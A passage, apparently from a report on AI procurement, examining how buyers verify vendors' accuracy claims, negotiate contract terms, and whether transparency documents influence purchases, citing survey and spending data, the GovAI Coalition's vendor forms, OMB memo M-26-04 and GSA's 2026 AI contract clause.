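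Such comparisons are slow. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes research in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary. At that pace, labeling 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 230 people. Mendel, which took part in the research, has its own software for detecting hallucinations, so it benefits if manual checking looks impractical. A reviewer looking only for severe errors would be faster, but even at five minutes per summary, the job would take 25,000 hours.

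Pieces could have used software for most of the checking, in which case the rate would depend on what the software missed. A hospital executive quoted in the 2023 announcement said clinicians rarely edited the summaries. The low number of edits is encouraging, but a busy doctor who leaves a summary unchanged may not have checked it.

The claim was surprising compared with other tests of medical AI, though none of this proves it false. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% and judged 44% of those significant, or about 650 significant errors per 100,000 sentences. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, reviewers found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses,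 or 3.4% (interval 2.5% to 4.5%). The tasks and definitions differ from those at Pieces, which also had people supervising its system. A hospital comparing the figures should have asked what counted as "severe" and whether Pieces counted errors before or after its staff had corrected them.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company paid no penalty and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. No court tested the claim, so the rate's accuracy remains unclear.

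Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* explains that under the settlement, Pieces must either disclose what an advertised measure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. According to HIPAA Journal, for five years it must also give customers documentation on its training data and models, known limits and likely misuses, though the state can end this term early. The hospitals could have asked for all of this before they signed, and *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that other buyers use the terms as a list of questions for their own vendors.

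### Putting the claims into a contract

Pieces at least put a guarantee in its contracts, which is unusual. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17% of AI contracts in one study included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary contracts for online software. Without that warranty, the property company might be unable to enforce anything it read in the vendor's brochure or system card. By the economists' reasoning, a good vendor should be glad to offer one, because it costs a bad vendor more. These warranties may be rare because vendors don't know their own failure rates well enough to promise anything, or because buyers don't ask for them.

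At this stage the vendor supplies a draft contract, and the buyer's lawyers review it. The clauses that matter most for AI cover data, model changes, liability and audits.

PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* points out that a clause letting a vendor "improve" its product, written before generative AI existed, may allow it to train models on whatever the customer puts in. If the customer is a property manager, that could include tenants' messages about arrears and illnesses. Some buyers have begun to object. Common Paper, which provides standard contracts, found that the share of cloud service agreements in its data that barred AI training rose from less than 1% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Those figures cover its own users, who may pay more attention to contract terms than most.

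The company's test can go out of date as soon as the model changes. Anthropic alone has released at least three versions of Fable in 2026. The contract could require 30 days' notice of a switch, a chance to rerun the 200 questions, and a right to leave if accuracy falls below an agreed level. The vendor can't safely promise more notice than the developer gives it, so this clause also depends on a firm that isn't party to the contract.

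Vendors usually limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. If the vendor caps its liability at the chatbot's annual fee of $30,000 and a mistake costs the property company $200,000, the company bears $170,000 of the loss. Business Law Today (2024) recommends that the vendor indemnify the buyer (cover certain losses and claims), because the buyer controls little beyond its own use of the system and the data it puts in. That is fair only for mistakes the buyer didn't cause. Buyers seem to be winning some of these arguments, since the share of agreements with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in Common Paper's data.

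ISACA also recommends audit rights. A small buyer could rarely afford an audit, and the vendor can't grant access to the developer's records. The property company would probably get more use from a right to download its own tenants' conversations, because its staff could then mark a sample at any time.

### After the sale

Once the chatbot is live, the company has better evidence because it no longer has to guess what tenants will ask, but it has less power to act on what it finds. If staff mark 50 randomly chosen answers a month, they will have another sample of 200 after four months, and a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would be fairly clear. Complaints are a poorer guide, since tenants may not notice a wrong answer.

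Someone has to be responsible for the marking, which is easy to drop when the lettings office is busy. The person who ran the original test may also have changed jobs. ISACA recommends having a way to switch back to an earlier version and training staff on when to question the chatbot.

At renewal, the company can check the vendor's claims against a year of its own records, including whether the vendor reported faults promptly. But by then staff have built their work around the chatbot, and the vendor knows that switching would be inconvenient. A buyer that waits until the last month to start its review has little room to bargain. Starting three months earlier would leave time to test a rival on the same 200 questions.

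### Whether buyers can do this

The people who would review an AI vendor often don't know how well their own organisation controls the AI it already has. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers people in IT audit, governance, security and privacy. Only 38% said their organisation had a comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% the year before, and 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. In a preview of the same poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 43% were confident their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and that 20% didn't know who would be ultimately responsible if AI caused harm.

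ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it gains if employers think their staff need training. A privacy officer who answers "don't know" may have a colleague on another team who does know. The questions are also about running AI, so the answers are only indirect evidence about buying it.

There is less evidence on buying itself. techUK's findings come from a half-day workshop in March 2026 for vendors, procurement staff, lawyers, risk managers and consultants. Its summary includes no vote or count, so the findings are the impressions of people who chose to attend, some of whom sell advice on these problems. techUK called vendors' disclosures "largely inadequate" and said buyers lacked either the leverage or the knowledge to demand more. That finding deserves more weight because it goes against the interest of techUK, whose members include technology vendors.

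Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a session in which the nonprofit's committee of business members advised NIST on standards for AI documentation. The members wanted plain language with worked examples, and a common template that each industry could adapt. They also wanted NIST to try its drafts on companies outside the technology sector. The nonprofit doesn't give the number of participants. Its committee is likely to include firms already interested in documentation, so if they find current documents hard to use, a property company without that interest will probably find them harder.

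Hospitals show that buyers can do more of their own checking. Among American hospitals that had adopted machine learning, the share that reported checking the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that reported checking for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%, and 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use. Hospitals have clinical experts on staff and obvious reasons to fear mistakes, so other businesses probably check less. In the study by IANS and Artico Search, only 29% of organisations had deliberately tried to make their AI systems fail. The hospital figures also don't include the size of the checks. A hospital could report checking a model after trying only 20 cases, and 20 cases without an error can't rule out a failure rate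 of one in ten.

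## Whether transparency decides which model a business buys

A business can read a vendor's documents, test its chatbot thoroughly, and still buy a rival's because it is cheaper. Comparing what buyers say they want with what they buy is one way to find out how much disclosure affects sales.

### What buyers say they want

In surveys, business buyers usually rank data protection among their top priorities. When Futurum, an analyst firm, asked organisations how they choose AI vendors, technical expertise came first, followed by data handling and privacy controls at 51% and price at 45%. The 306 executives in Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* prioritised security and integration, and favoured predictable pricing.

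These answers are weak evidence of whether buyers use safety documents. Privacy controls determine what happens to the buyer's own data, while a system card mostly describes what a model might do. A buyer could care a great deal about privacy controls and never open a system card. "Security" could also mean anything from password rules to the risk of a model breaking into other companies' computers.

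Futurum's top three percentages add up to well over 100, so respondents could evidently pick several criteria. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the 51% would pay more for privacy controls, or accept a less accurate product to get them. Choosing privacy didn't commit respondents to anything, and few managers would tell a researcher that they don't care about it.

A better survey would make buyers weigh transparency against price. Researchers could describe two vendors that differ only in price and in whether they publish their safety tests, and vary the price gap. If half of buyers still chose the more open vendor when it charged $33,000 and its rival charged $30,000, the published tests would be worth about $3,000 to the typical buyer. There seems to be no good published study of this kind on AI vendors' safety documents.

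*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), one of the more detailed surveys, reports the answers of 100 senior executives at very large companies. It comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The sample wasn't random, and the firm acknowledges that it may over-represent companies that are ahead in using AI. When an established supplier offered a suitable product, 65% of the executives preferred to buy from it, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler procurement.

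Published documents probably contribute little to that kind of trust. Microsoft led the survey in both office chat assistants and coding tools, although it had declined to take part in the transparency index. Its customers have years of experience with the company and a contract that their lawyers have already approved.

Trust in AI developers also grew while disclosure didn't. In March 2024, about 40% of the companies surveyed were comfortable getting models directly from the developer instead of through a cloud provider. Wang and colleagues put the figure at about 80% by January 2026. Developers probably didn't become much more open in that time, even allowing for the stricter questions in the 2025 transparency index. Companies' experience of using the models is a more likely explanation for the increase in trust.

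### What buyers pay for

Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, publishes monthly figures on which AI vendors American businesses pay. The figures are based on payments by more than 70,000 businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Ramp helps companies manage their spending, so it has an interest in stories about runaway AI costs, but its data record payments rather than opinions.

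Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reported that 35.8% of these businesses paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic moved ahead in April 2026, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%. By October 2026 the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Ramp has changed how it tracks vendors, so the size of the shift over the whole year is uncertain.

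Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in the transparency index, which could support the view that openness sells, but xAI (now SpaceXAI) won business customers without a record of openness. It tied for last place in the index, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says it shared no information about its model's risks or what it did to reduce them. In October 2026 it gained business customers faster than either leader, going from about 4.1% of Ramp's businesses to 6.3%. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, credits its coding product and a popular agent. SpaceXAI may disclose more now than it did when the researchers scored it, since California's law has taken effect.

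Buyers mostly say they switched because of what the models can do. Executives who used Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis consistently told Wang and colleagues that rapid improvements had persuaded them, and 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models. Cost also matters, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some businesses said they had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. A company that moves its staff from Anthropic's Fable to the cheaper Sonnet is still buying from the same vendor, so transparency is unlikely to have influenced the decision.

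The type of customer is another possible explanation for Anthropic's rise. Kharazian's *What drives AI adoption?* found that 66% of venture-backed businesses paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. Anthropic also led in information, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector. Banks and technology start-ups may read safety documents more carefully than restaurants do. But they also write more software, which is what Anthropic's models are best known for, and the payment data can't separate the two explanations.

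Many businesses use more than one model. Of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 81% were using or testing three or more families of models. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of Ramp's businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year earlier. A bank might use one vendor for marketing copy and give customers' records only to another whose documents it trusts more. Ramp's data would show only that the bank pays both.

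Buyers who expect to switch also have less reason to study a vendor's long-term promises. The finance chief of Fireblocks, a digital-assets company, says in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space." But leaving a vendor can't undo a data leak, which may be part of why buyers rank privacy so high.

### When documents were missing or the news was bad

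Vendors differ in so many ways that comparing their market shares can't isolate the effect of disclosure. Sudden events are more useful because researchers can compare the same vendor before and after.

Stanford HAI reports that Google was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Yet Google was one of the companies gaining ground among large businesses in the survey by Wang and colleagues. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one the next month. A year later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* described xAI's latest growth as its fastest since July 2025, which suggests that xAI's sales grew quickly in the month it released Grok 4.

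In both cases the document was missing when a new model came out, so buyers who wanted a more capable model could have outnumbered those who minded that it was missing. A late document offers a better test than one that never appears, because the information about the model changes while the model stays the same. If businesses had been waiting for Google's model card, purchases of Gemini should have jumped when the card came out. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of purchases before and after.

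In 2026 there were two further events to examine. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Then on 28 September, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The share of Ramp's businesses paying each company hardly moved:

| Month in 2026 | What had happened | OpenAI | Anthropic |
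|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI disclosed the break-in | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | First full month after the disclosure | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | News of the shelved model came at the end of the month | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| October | First full month after that news | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Anthropic's July figure and both September figures come from subtracting the monthly changes that Ramp reported.

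If one in 20 of OpenAI's business customers had left because of the break-in, and new ones hadn't replaced them, its share would have fallen by two points, which it didn't. If one in 200 had left, the fall would have been 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly changes. The figures are good evidence against a large loss of customers, but a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

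These figures also give a five-person firm and a bank equal weight. According to Kharazian, about 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. If a large customer halved its use of OpenAI but kept its account, OpenAI's share would not change. A customer alarmed by the break-in also had no obviously safer choice between the two leading vendors, because Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own.

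Spending figures would show whether customers were spending less on a vendor without dropping it, but the figures for October and November point in different directions. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending on OpenAI's models rose 2.1% in October and fell 6.2% in November, while spending on Anthropic's rose 0.5% and then 5.5%. It doesn't give a cause. Customers may have rewarded OpenAI's caution in October, or punished it in November for having no new model. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), and two months of data aren't enough to separate the effects of these events from customers' reactions to OpenAI's caution.

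Even with perfect data, the effect of shelving the model on sales would be hard to interpret. Customers who heard the news learned that OpenAI was willing to stop an unsafe release, but also that it had built a model with those faults. They also lost the chance to buy a new product. Flat sales could mean that buyers ignored the news or that their positive and negative reactions cancelled out.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned what the company would do rather than what it published. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Two months later, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data.

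By Spence's reasoning, giving up a customer as large as the US government is a more convincing signal than publishing a long report, because a company that cared only about sales would have been less willing to do it. Some businesses may have liked Anthropic better as a result. But Anthropic's share had been rising quickly well before February, and its models were improving, so the dispute may have made no difference. At most, the case shows that a public dispute with the government didn't stop private companies from buying.

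### Vendors that say trust sells

Companies that publish a lot about safety often suggest that customers value it. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it had to describe its business to investors. On the cover, it describes its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

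Anthropic also warned in its S-1 filing that its principles could lose it business. In about 94 pages on risks, the company says the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay buying, not buy at all or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Neither the sales claims nor the risk warnings in an S-1 are good evidence of what customers do. In *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Barnes (2026) calls a typical S-1 a mixture of due-diligence box-checking and sales pitch. The pitch is meant to attract investors. The warnings help protect the company if shareholders later sue over a listed risk, so lawyers include many things that may never happen. The cover also carries the standard notice that the financial regulator has not judged whether the filing is accurate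 or adequate.

A specific number would deserve more weight, since a company can be liable for material falsehoods in such a filing. For example, a vendor could report how many sales it lost because a customer found its safety documents inadequate. The vendor would still have to rely on what customers told it. Customers don't always explain why they left for a cheaper product, and those who stay may praise the things they know the vendor is proud of.

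Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic seems to have doubted that investors would pay extra for caution. This isn't direct evidence of what its customers think, but it would be odd for the company to play down its caution if that caution gave it a commercial advantage.

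Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to the quality of its models compared with rivals', and also mentions problems over how Fable retains customers' data. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% higher than three months earlier. His explanation is an outsider's judgement, but the point about data fits the surveys. A business may well read a vendor's terms closely when they affect its own records, even if it doesn't read 200 pages about biological weapons.

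### Why companies that sell to businesses disclose more

The best statistical argument that business buyers reward openness is the high average score of business-focused companies in the transparency index, which Wan and colleagues attribute to customers' demands. But a company's own strategy could also explain it, as could some third factor, such as selling smaller models with fewer secrets worth protecting. Each explanation predicts something different:

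| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Customers demand it | A company discloses more after it starts selling to businesses, mostly on topics that buyers ask about, and wins more sales as a result |
| The company chooses it | Disclosure changes when the company's leaders or plans change, even if its customers stay the same |
| A third factor causes both | The gap disappears among companies with similar models, costs and legal risks |

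Changes within a single company are more informative than the averages, and they don't fit the first explanation well. OpenAI's score fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, more than half of its revenue came from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan. Anthropic has long been strong with business customers. Stanford CRFM notes that it wrote its own report for the index in 2024 but left the researchers to compile one in 2025. Both companies seem to have sold to more and more businesses without feeling much pressure to answer the questions in the index.

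The size of the gap on each topic is a second clue to its cause. The gap is widest for what went into a model, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others. A corporate lawyer has good reason to ask whether training data came from pirated books, but it is harder to see why many customers would insist on knowing how much energy the training used. If customers' demands were the main cause, the gap should be large for training data and small for energy use.

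Stanford HAI's preferred explanation, each company's own choice, seems the most likely, although customers may have influenced that choice. The third explanation also remains possible because the index includes only four business-focused companies, and IBM is far ahead of the other three.

### A condition of entry or a reason to choose

Transparency could matter to buyers as a minimum requirement without showing up in market shares. Suppose ten vendors offer a chatbot to a bank, and the bank rejects three because they have no SOC 2 report. The other seven then compete on accuracy and price. The report doesn't help predict which of them wins, because they all have one, but the winner would have lost the sale without it.

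Vendors' incentives depend on whether buyers treat transparency as a minimum requirement or prefer more open vendors. If it is only a minimum requirement, a vendor gains a lot from meeting it and nothing from going further, so IBM would sell no more software with its transparency score of 95 than with a 60. If buyers prefer openness, each useful disclosure should bring in some extra business. Most of the evidence fits a minimum requirement better. Buyers say they care about security and privacy, and vendors routinely supply reports on those subjects, but the vendors that disclose most about their models don't seem to gain market share because of it.

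Most private buyers may not require system cards or safety frameworks, since techUK found that few ask for model cards. Regulated companies such as banks may be stricter, but there seems to be no good study of how often businesses reject an AI vendor for lacking safety documents.

A minimum requirement can also favour large, established suppliers. A company that has already approved Microsoft as a supplier can often add one of its AI products without repeating the whole review, while a start-up has to answer every question. That may be part of what the executives meant by simpler procurement. The start-up could be more open and still lose the sale because the buyer can avoid the work of reading its documents by choosing a supplier it has already approved.

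Researchers would need records of the vendors that buyers rejected, as well as those they chose, to check whether missing documents kept vendors off the shortlist and whether better documents helped those on it. Private companies rarely publish such records, but government agencies often have to state their criteria and keep the scores they gave each bidder.

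## How governments use vendor documents when buying AI

Many American cities and states now ask AI vendors a common set of questions and publish the answers, which few private buyers do. The questions come from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that formed in 2023 and has more than 600 public bodies as members. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions about what a system does, how the vendor built and tested it, and how the vendor governs its use of AI. Vendors usually have to complete the form before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry.

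### What vendors write when cities ask

Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. They scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. On each topic, a form got one point for little or no relevant information, two for a partial answer and three for a substantive one. Two researchers scored each form separately and settled their disagreements. Both had expertise in evaluating AI, because earlier research had found that procurement staff often lack the technical knowledge to judge such answers.

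Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, such as processing building permits or spotting run-down properties, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks on this topic. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark, 10 got the middle one and 7 got the highest. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". The vendor of a chatbot for residents got the middle mark for naming public government webpages as its source. Even vendors who got that mark rarely said which places their data came from. Many vendors left the question about responsible-AI practices blank, gave a broken link or wrote that their policies were still in progress.

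Test results would help a buyer most, but 21 of the forms contained none. Most of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Vendors that gave numbers usually described the test data only as internal or proprietary, and none used a public test. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". If its chatbot got 18 of 20 questions right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it got 900 of 1,000 right, the range would be 88% to 92%. A city can't tell how many questions the vendor used, or whether they resembled those its residents would ask.

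The typical vendor probably discloses less than this, because the forms came from companies that had chosen to deal with the coalition and the interviews came from people active in it. Kuehnert and colleagues also warn that a low score may reflect what a company can safely put in a public document rather than how carefully it works. A vendor that kept thorough tests private would score the same as one that had run none.

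### One form with three purposes

The people interviewed wanted different things from the form. Vendors mostly saw it as a chance to advertise. The registry works like a marketplace, and for a small company the form may be the first thing a potential customer reads. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure is useful, but a city can't tell from it how many of those reports contained mistakes. Some officials wanted advertising too. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

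Other officials wanted to use the form to judge quality. They asked where training data came from, whether a vendor would train its system on the city's data and how the product might change after the sale. Most of the vendors said they supported stricter evaluation, since it would help good products stand out. Both groups admitted that agencies might have no one who could interpret a detailed answer. Agencies therefore often relied on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates instead.

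The third purpose was to start a working relationship. Several vendors thought that being open would benefit them over time, and one said that sharing more had brought better opportunities with state and local governments. An official described a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it didn't think the agency was trying to catch it in a mistake.

These purposes conflict. Suppose one vendor writes that its chatbot got 20 of 200 test questions wrong, and a rival writes that its product has "high accuracy". An official judging quality should prefer the first answer because it contains evidence, but an official skimming the registry for a product to try may well prefer the second. Like the players in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, a busy official may not be suspicious enough of missing figures, in which case the first vendor would lose a sale by answering the question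 properly.

### Why vendors held back

Vendors said they disclosed so little mainly because anything they write to a public agency may become public under freedom-of-information laws, and competitors can request it. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Small companies without lawyers were especially cautious. They were reluctant to describe the instructions they give their models or how they adapt those models, because they regard these as their advantage over rivals.

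Many vendors also build on a larger company's model and don't know what went into it. Some described themselves as integrators and said that results depended on the customer's data and setup. Several people suggested letting vendors pick the underlying model from a standard list. This would be an easy improvement, and it would let a city look up the developer's own system card instead of reading a vendor's guess about the model.

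Both reasons explain the gaps on training data and design better than they explain the missing test results. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how a chatbot works from knowing that it answered 180 of 200 questions correctly. A vendor can also test its finished product without knowing anything about the training data. So the 21 vendors that reported no results probably had other reasons. They may not have run a proper test, may have disliked the result, or may have noticed that nobody turned them down for leaving it out. The interviews are unlikely to settle this, because a vendor would rather cite trade secrets than admit it hadn't tested its product.

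### The case for treating the form as a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works poorly for assessing a product but well for starting a discussion. Officials can use incomplete answers to decide what to ask next. If a vendor writes that poor results "totally depend on the use case", the city can describe its own use and ask again. If the vendor says it controls bias through mandatory human review, the city can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. They suggest that agencies tell each other how well products worked, and that buyers combine the form with trials, tests and independent audits.

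This advice is sensible for a city with a few knowledgeable staff, but harder to follow for a small office where one person handles all the computer systems and has no time for follow-up questions. A conversation also helps only the agency that takes part in it. If 300 agencies want to know a chatbot's error rate, each has to ask separately, and residents may never see the answer. Vendors tell a city more in conversation partly because it leaves less of a record for the public to see.

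A longer form probably wouldn't solve the problem, because vendors could fill it with more of the same general statements. Narrower questions about test results, like those a careful private buyer would ask, might work better, with everything else left for discussion. A vendor could still refuse to answer, but the refusal would be much more obvious from a blank next to "number wrong" than from a vague paragraph.

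The study doesn't link the forms to contracts, so it can't show whether vendors with better answers won more business. It suggests that a poor answer rarely ruled a vendor out. Coalition reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

### What federal agencies must request

Federal agencies have firmer instructions. In December 2025 the director of the White House budget office, Russell Vought, told them what to request whenever they buy a large language model. The memorandum, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is usually known by its number, M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for:

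- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card
- guides or other material that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report bad answers.

An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, such as when the public will use the model directly. It can request the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and details of any filters a reseller has added. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator.

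Under M-26-04, agencies use the system card and other documents only to judge whether a model meets two principles. These come from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the executive order that M-26-04 carries out, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning truthful, accurate and open about uncertainty. A developer's system card might devote fifty pages to biological weapons and rogue behaviour, but the agency doesn't have to form a view on them.

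Truth-seeking overlaps with what most buyers want. A benefits office needs a model that gives correct answers and admits when it doesn't know, and it can test for both. Neutrality is harder to check because the order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, and an agency can't tell from a model's answers what its developer intended. Two vendors' models could give the same slanted answer to a question about taxes, one on purpose and the other because of its training data. Neutrality also matters little for many purchases. Vought notes that an agency buying software to summarise cybersecurity incidents will care more about truthfulness.

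The minimum is also easy to meet. All thirteen companies in the transparency index already published terms of use, and the large developers routinely publish system cards. Spence's reasoning implies that a requirement every vendor can meet doesn't help an agency tell the good vendors from the rest. M-26-04 lets an agency use the documents to compare bids if it says so when inviting them, but otherwise the documents only determine whether a vendor is eligible.

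M-26-04 is stricter about consequences. Agencies must state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to the vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor violates them and refuses to fix the violation. The False Claims Act also lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment. A false statement is therefore riskier for a vendor in a federal bid than in a brochure. But this only helps with statements precise enough to be false, and the required documents don't have to include many of those.

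The rules don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where feasible. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

### Should vendors assess themselves?

Almost everything an agency receives under M-26-04 comes from the vendor seeking the contract or the developer that supplies that vendor. The vendor chooses the bias tests, runs them and reports the results. Kuehnert and colleagues urge policymakers to be wary of any system that relies on vendors' self-reporting, whether voluntary or required by law.

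A vendor that chooses which tests to report can make a mediocre model look good without lying. Suppose ten reasonable tests of political neutrality exist, and a mediocre model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A vendor that runs all ten and reports only the best result can therefore almost always report a pass. If the agency named one test in advance, that chance would fall to 50%, at no extra cost.

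Agencies have good reasons to ask for little, though. They often buy models through resellers or as part of other software, and those sellers can pass on only what the developer gives them. If the government demanded more than a reseller could get, it would exclude the reseller without learning anything new. Vought also advises agencies, where practicable, not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Few agencies could make use of the weights, and a leak would seriously harm the developer.

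BSA, a software trade group, made a broader version of this case in comments on a later federal proposal. It argued that heavy contract terms would limit the government's access to the most advanced AI, and that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to the developers above them in the supply chain. BSA's members would benefit from lighter terms, but the point about developers is right.

That is a good argument against demanding more documents, but it hardly applies to testing, because an agency can ask the finished product 200 questions without the developer's help, as the property company could. The federal government's main purchasing agency has since moved toward this kind of testing.

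### From the March draft to the clause now in force

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy goods and services, so its standard terms reach a large part of the market. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that contracting officers would have had to put in every contract for AI capabilities. The clause covered data rights, disclosure, security and performance, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what contractors owe the government when they supply AI.

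Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a narrower draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the new draft focused on language models that process government data and exempted models that were built into common commercial products or incidental to what the agency was buying. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections, including to the draft's "unbiased AI principles" and its possible exclusion of open-source AI.

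GSA issued the final version at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which means that GSA can apply it as policy now and go through formal rule-making later. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, set out what had changed, and the law firm Wiley gave further terms in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A technology blogger, Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, went through the parts on testing and replacement models. The main terms are these:

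| Subject | What the clause requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The vendor makes reasonable efforts to keep answers accurate and objective, and the model must admit uncertainty | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Changes for the worse | The vendor reports, within seven days, a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change |
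| Replacement models | The agency can try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | "Reasonable efforts", and weaker duties if another company controls the model |
| Breaches of the clause | The vendor reports a material violation within 72 hours | Material violations only |
| Records of what an AI agent did | The vendor supplies a summary of recorded steps, sources and access by human reviewers | Only what the system records |
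| Government tests | The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | The vendor need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Suspension | The government can stop using the model at any time | None |

If a change makes a product worse, the report must describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found. Most system cards describe a model only as it was at release. With these reports, an agency could learn that an update had made its chatbot less truthful even if the product's name hadn't changed.

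But the deadline depends on the vendor noticing a problem. A vendor that never tests its updates will have nothing to report, so it will look more reliable than one that tests every update and has to report what it finds. The government's right to run its own tests reduces the incentive to skip testing, because an agency might find the fault first. Zava points out that these tests apply to the system as the agency's staff use it. A vendor therefore can't satisfy the clause by demonstrating a separate copy that behaves better.

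GSA's final clause also treats ideology differently. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on building in partisan judgments. The vendor now promises only reasonable efforts towards factual answers, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Government testing is an improvement on vendors assessing themselves, provided the tests are fair. However, the clause also lets the government decide what else to test for, so a vendor could fail a test it had no way of anticipating.

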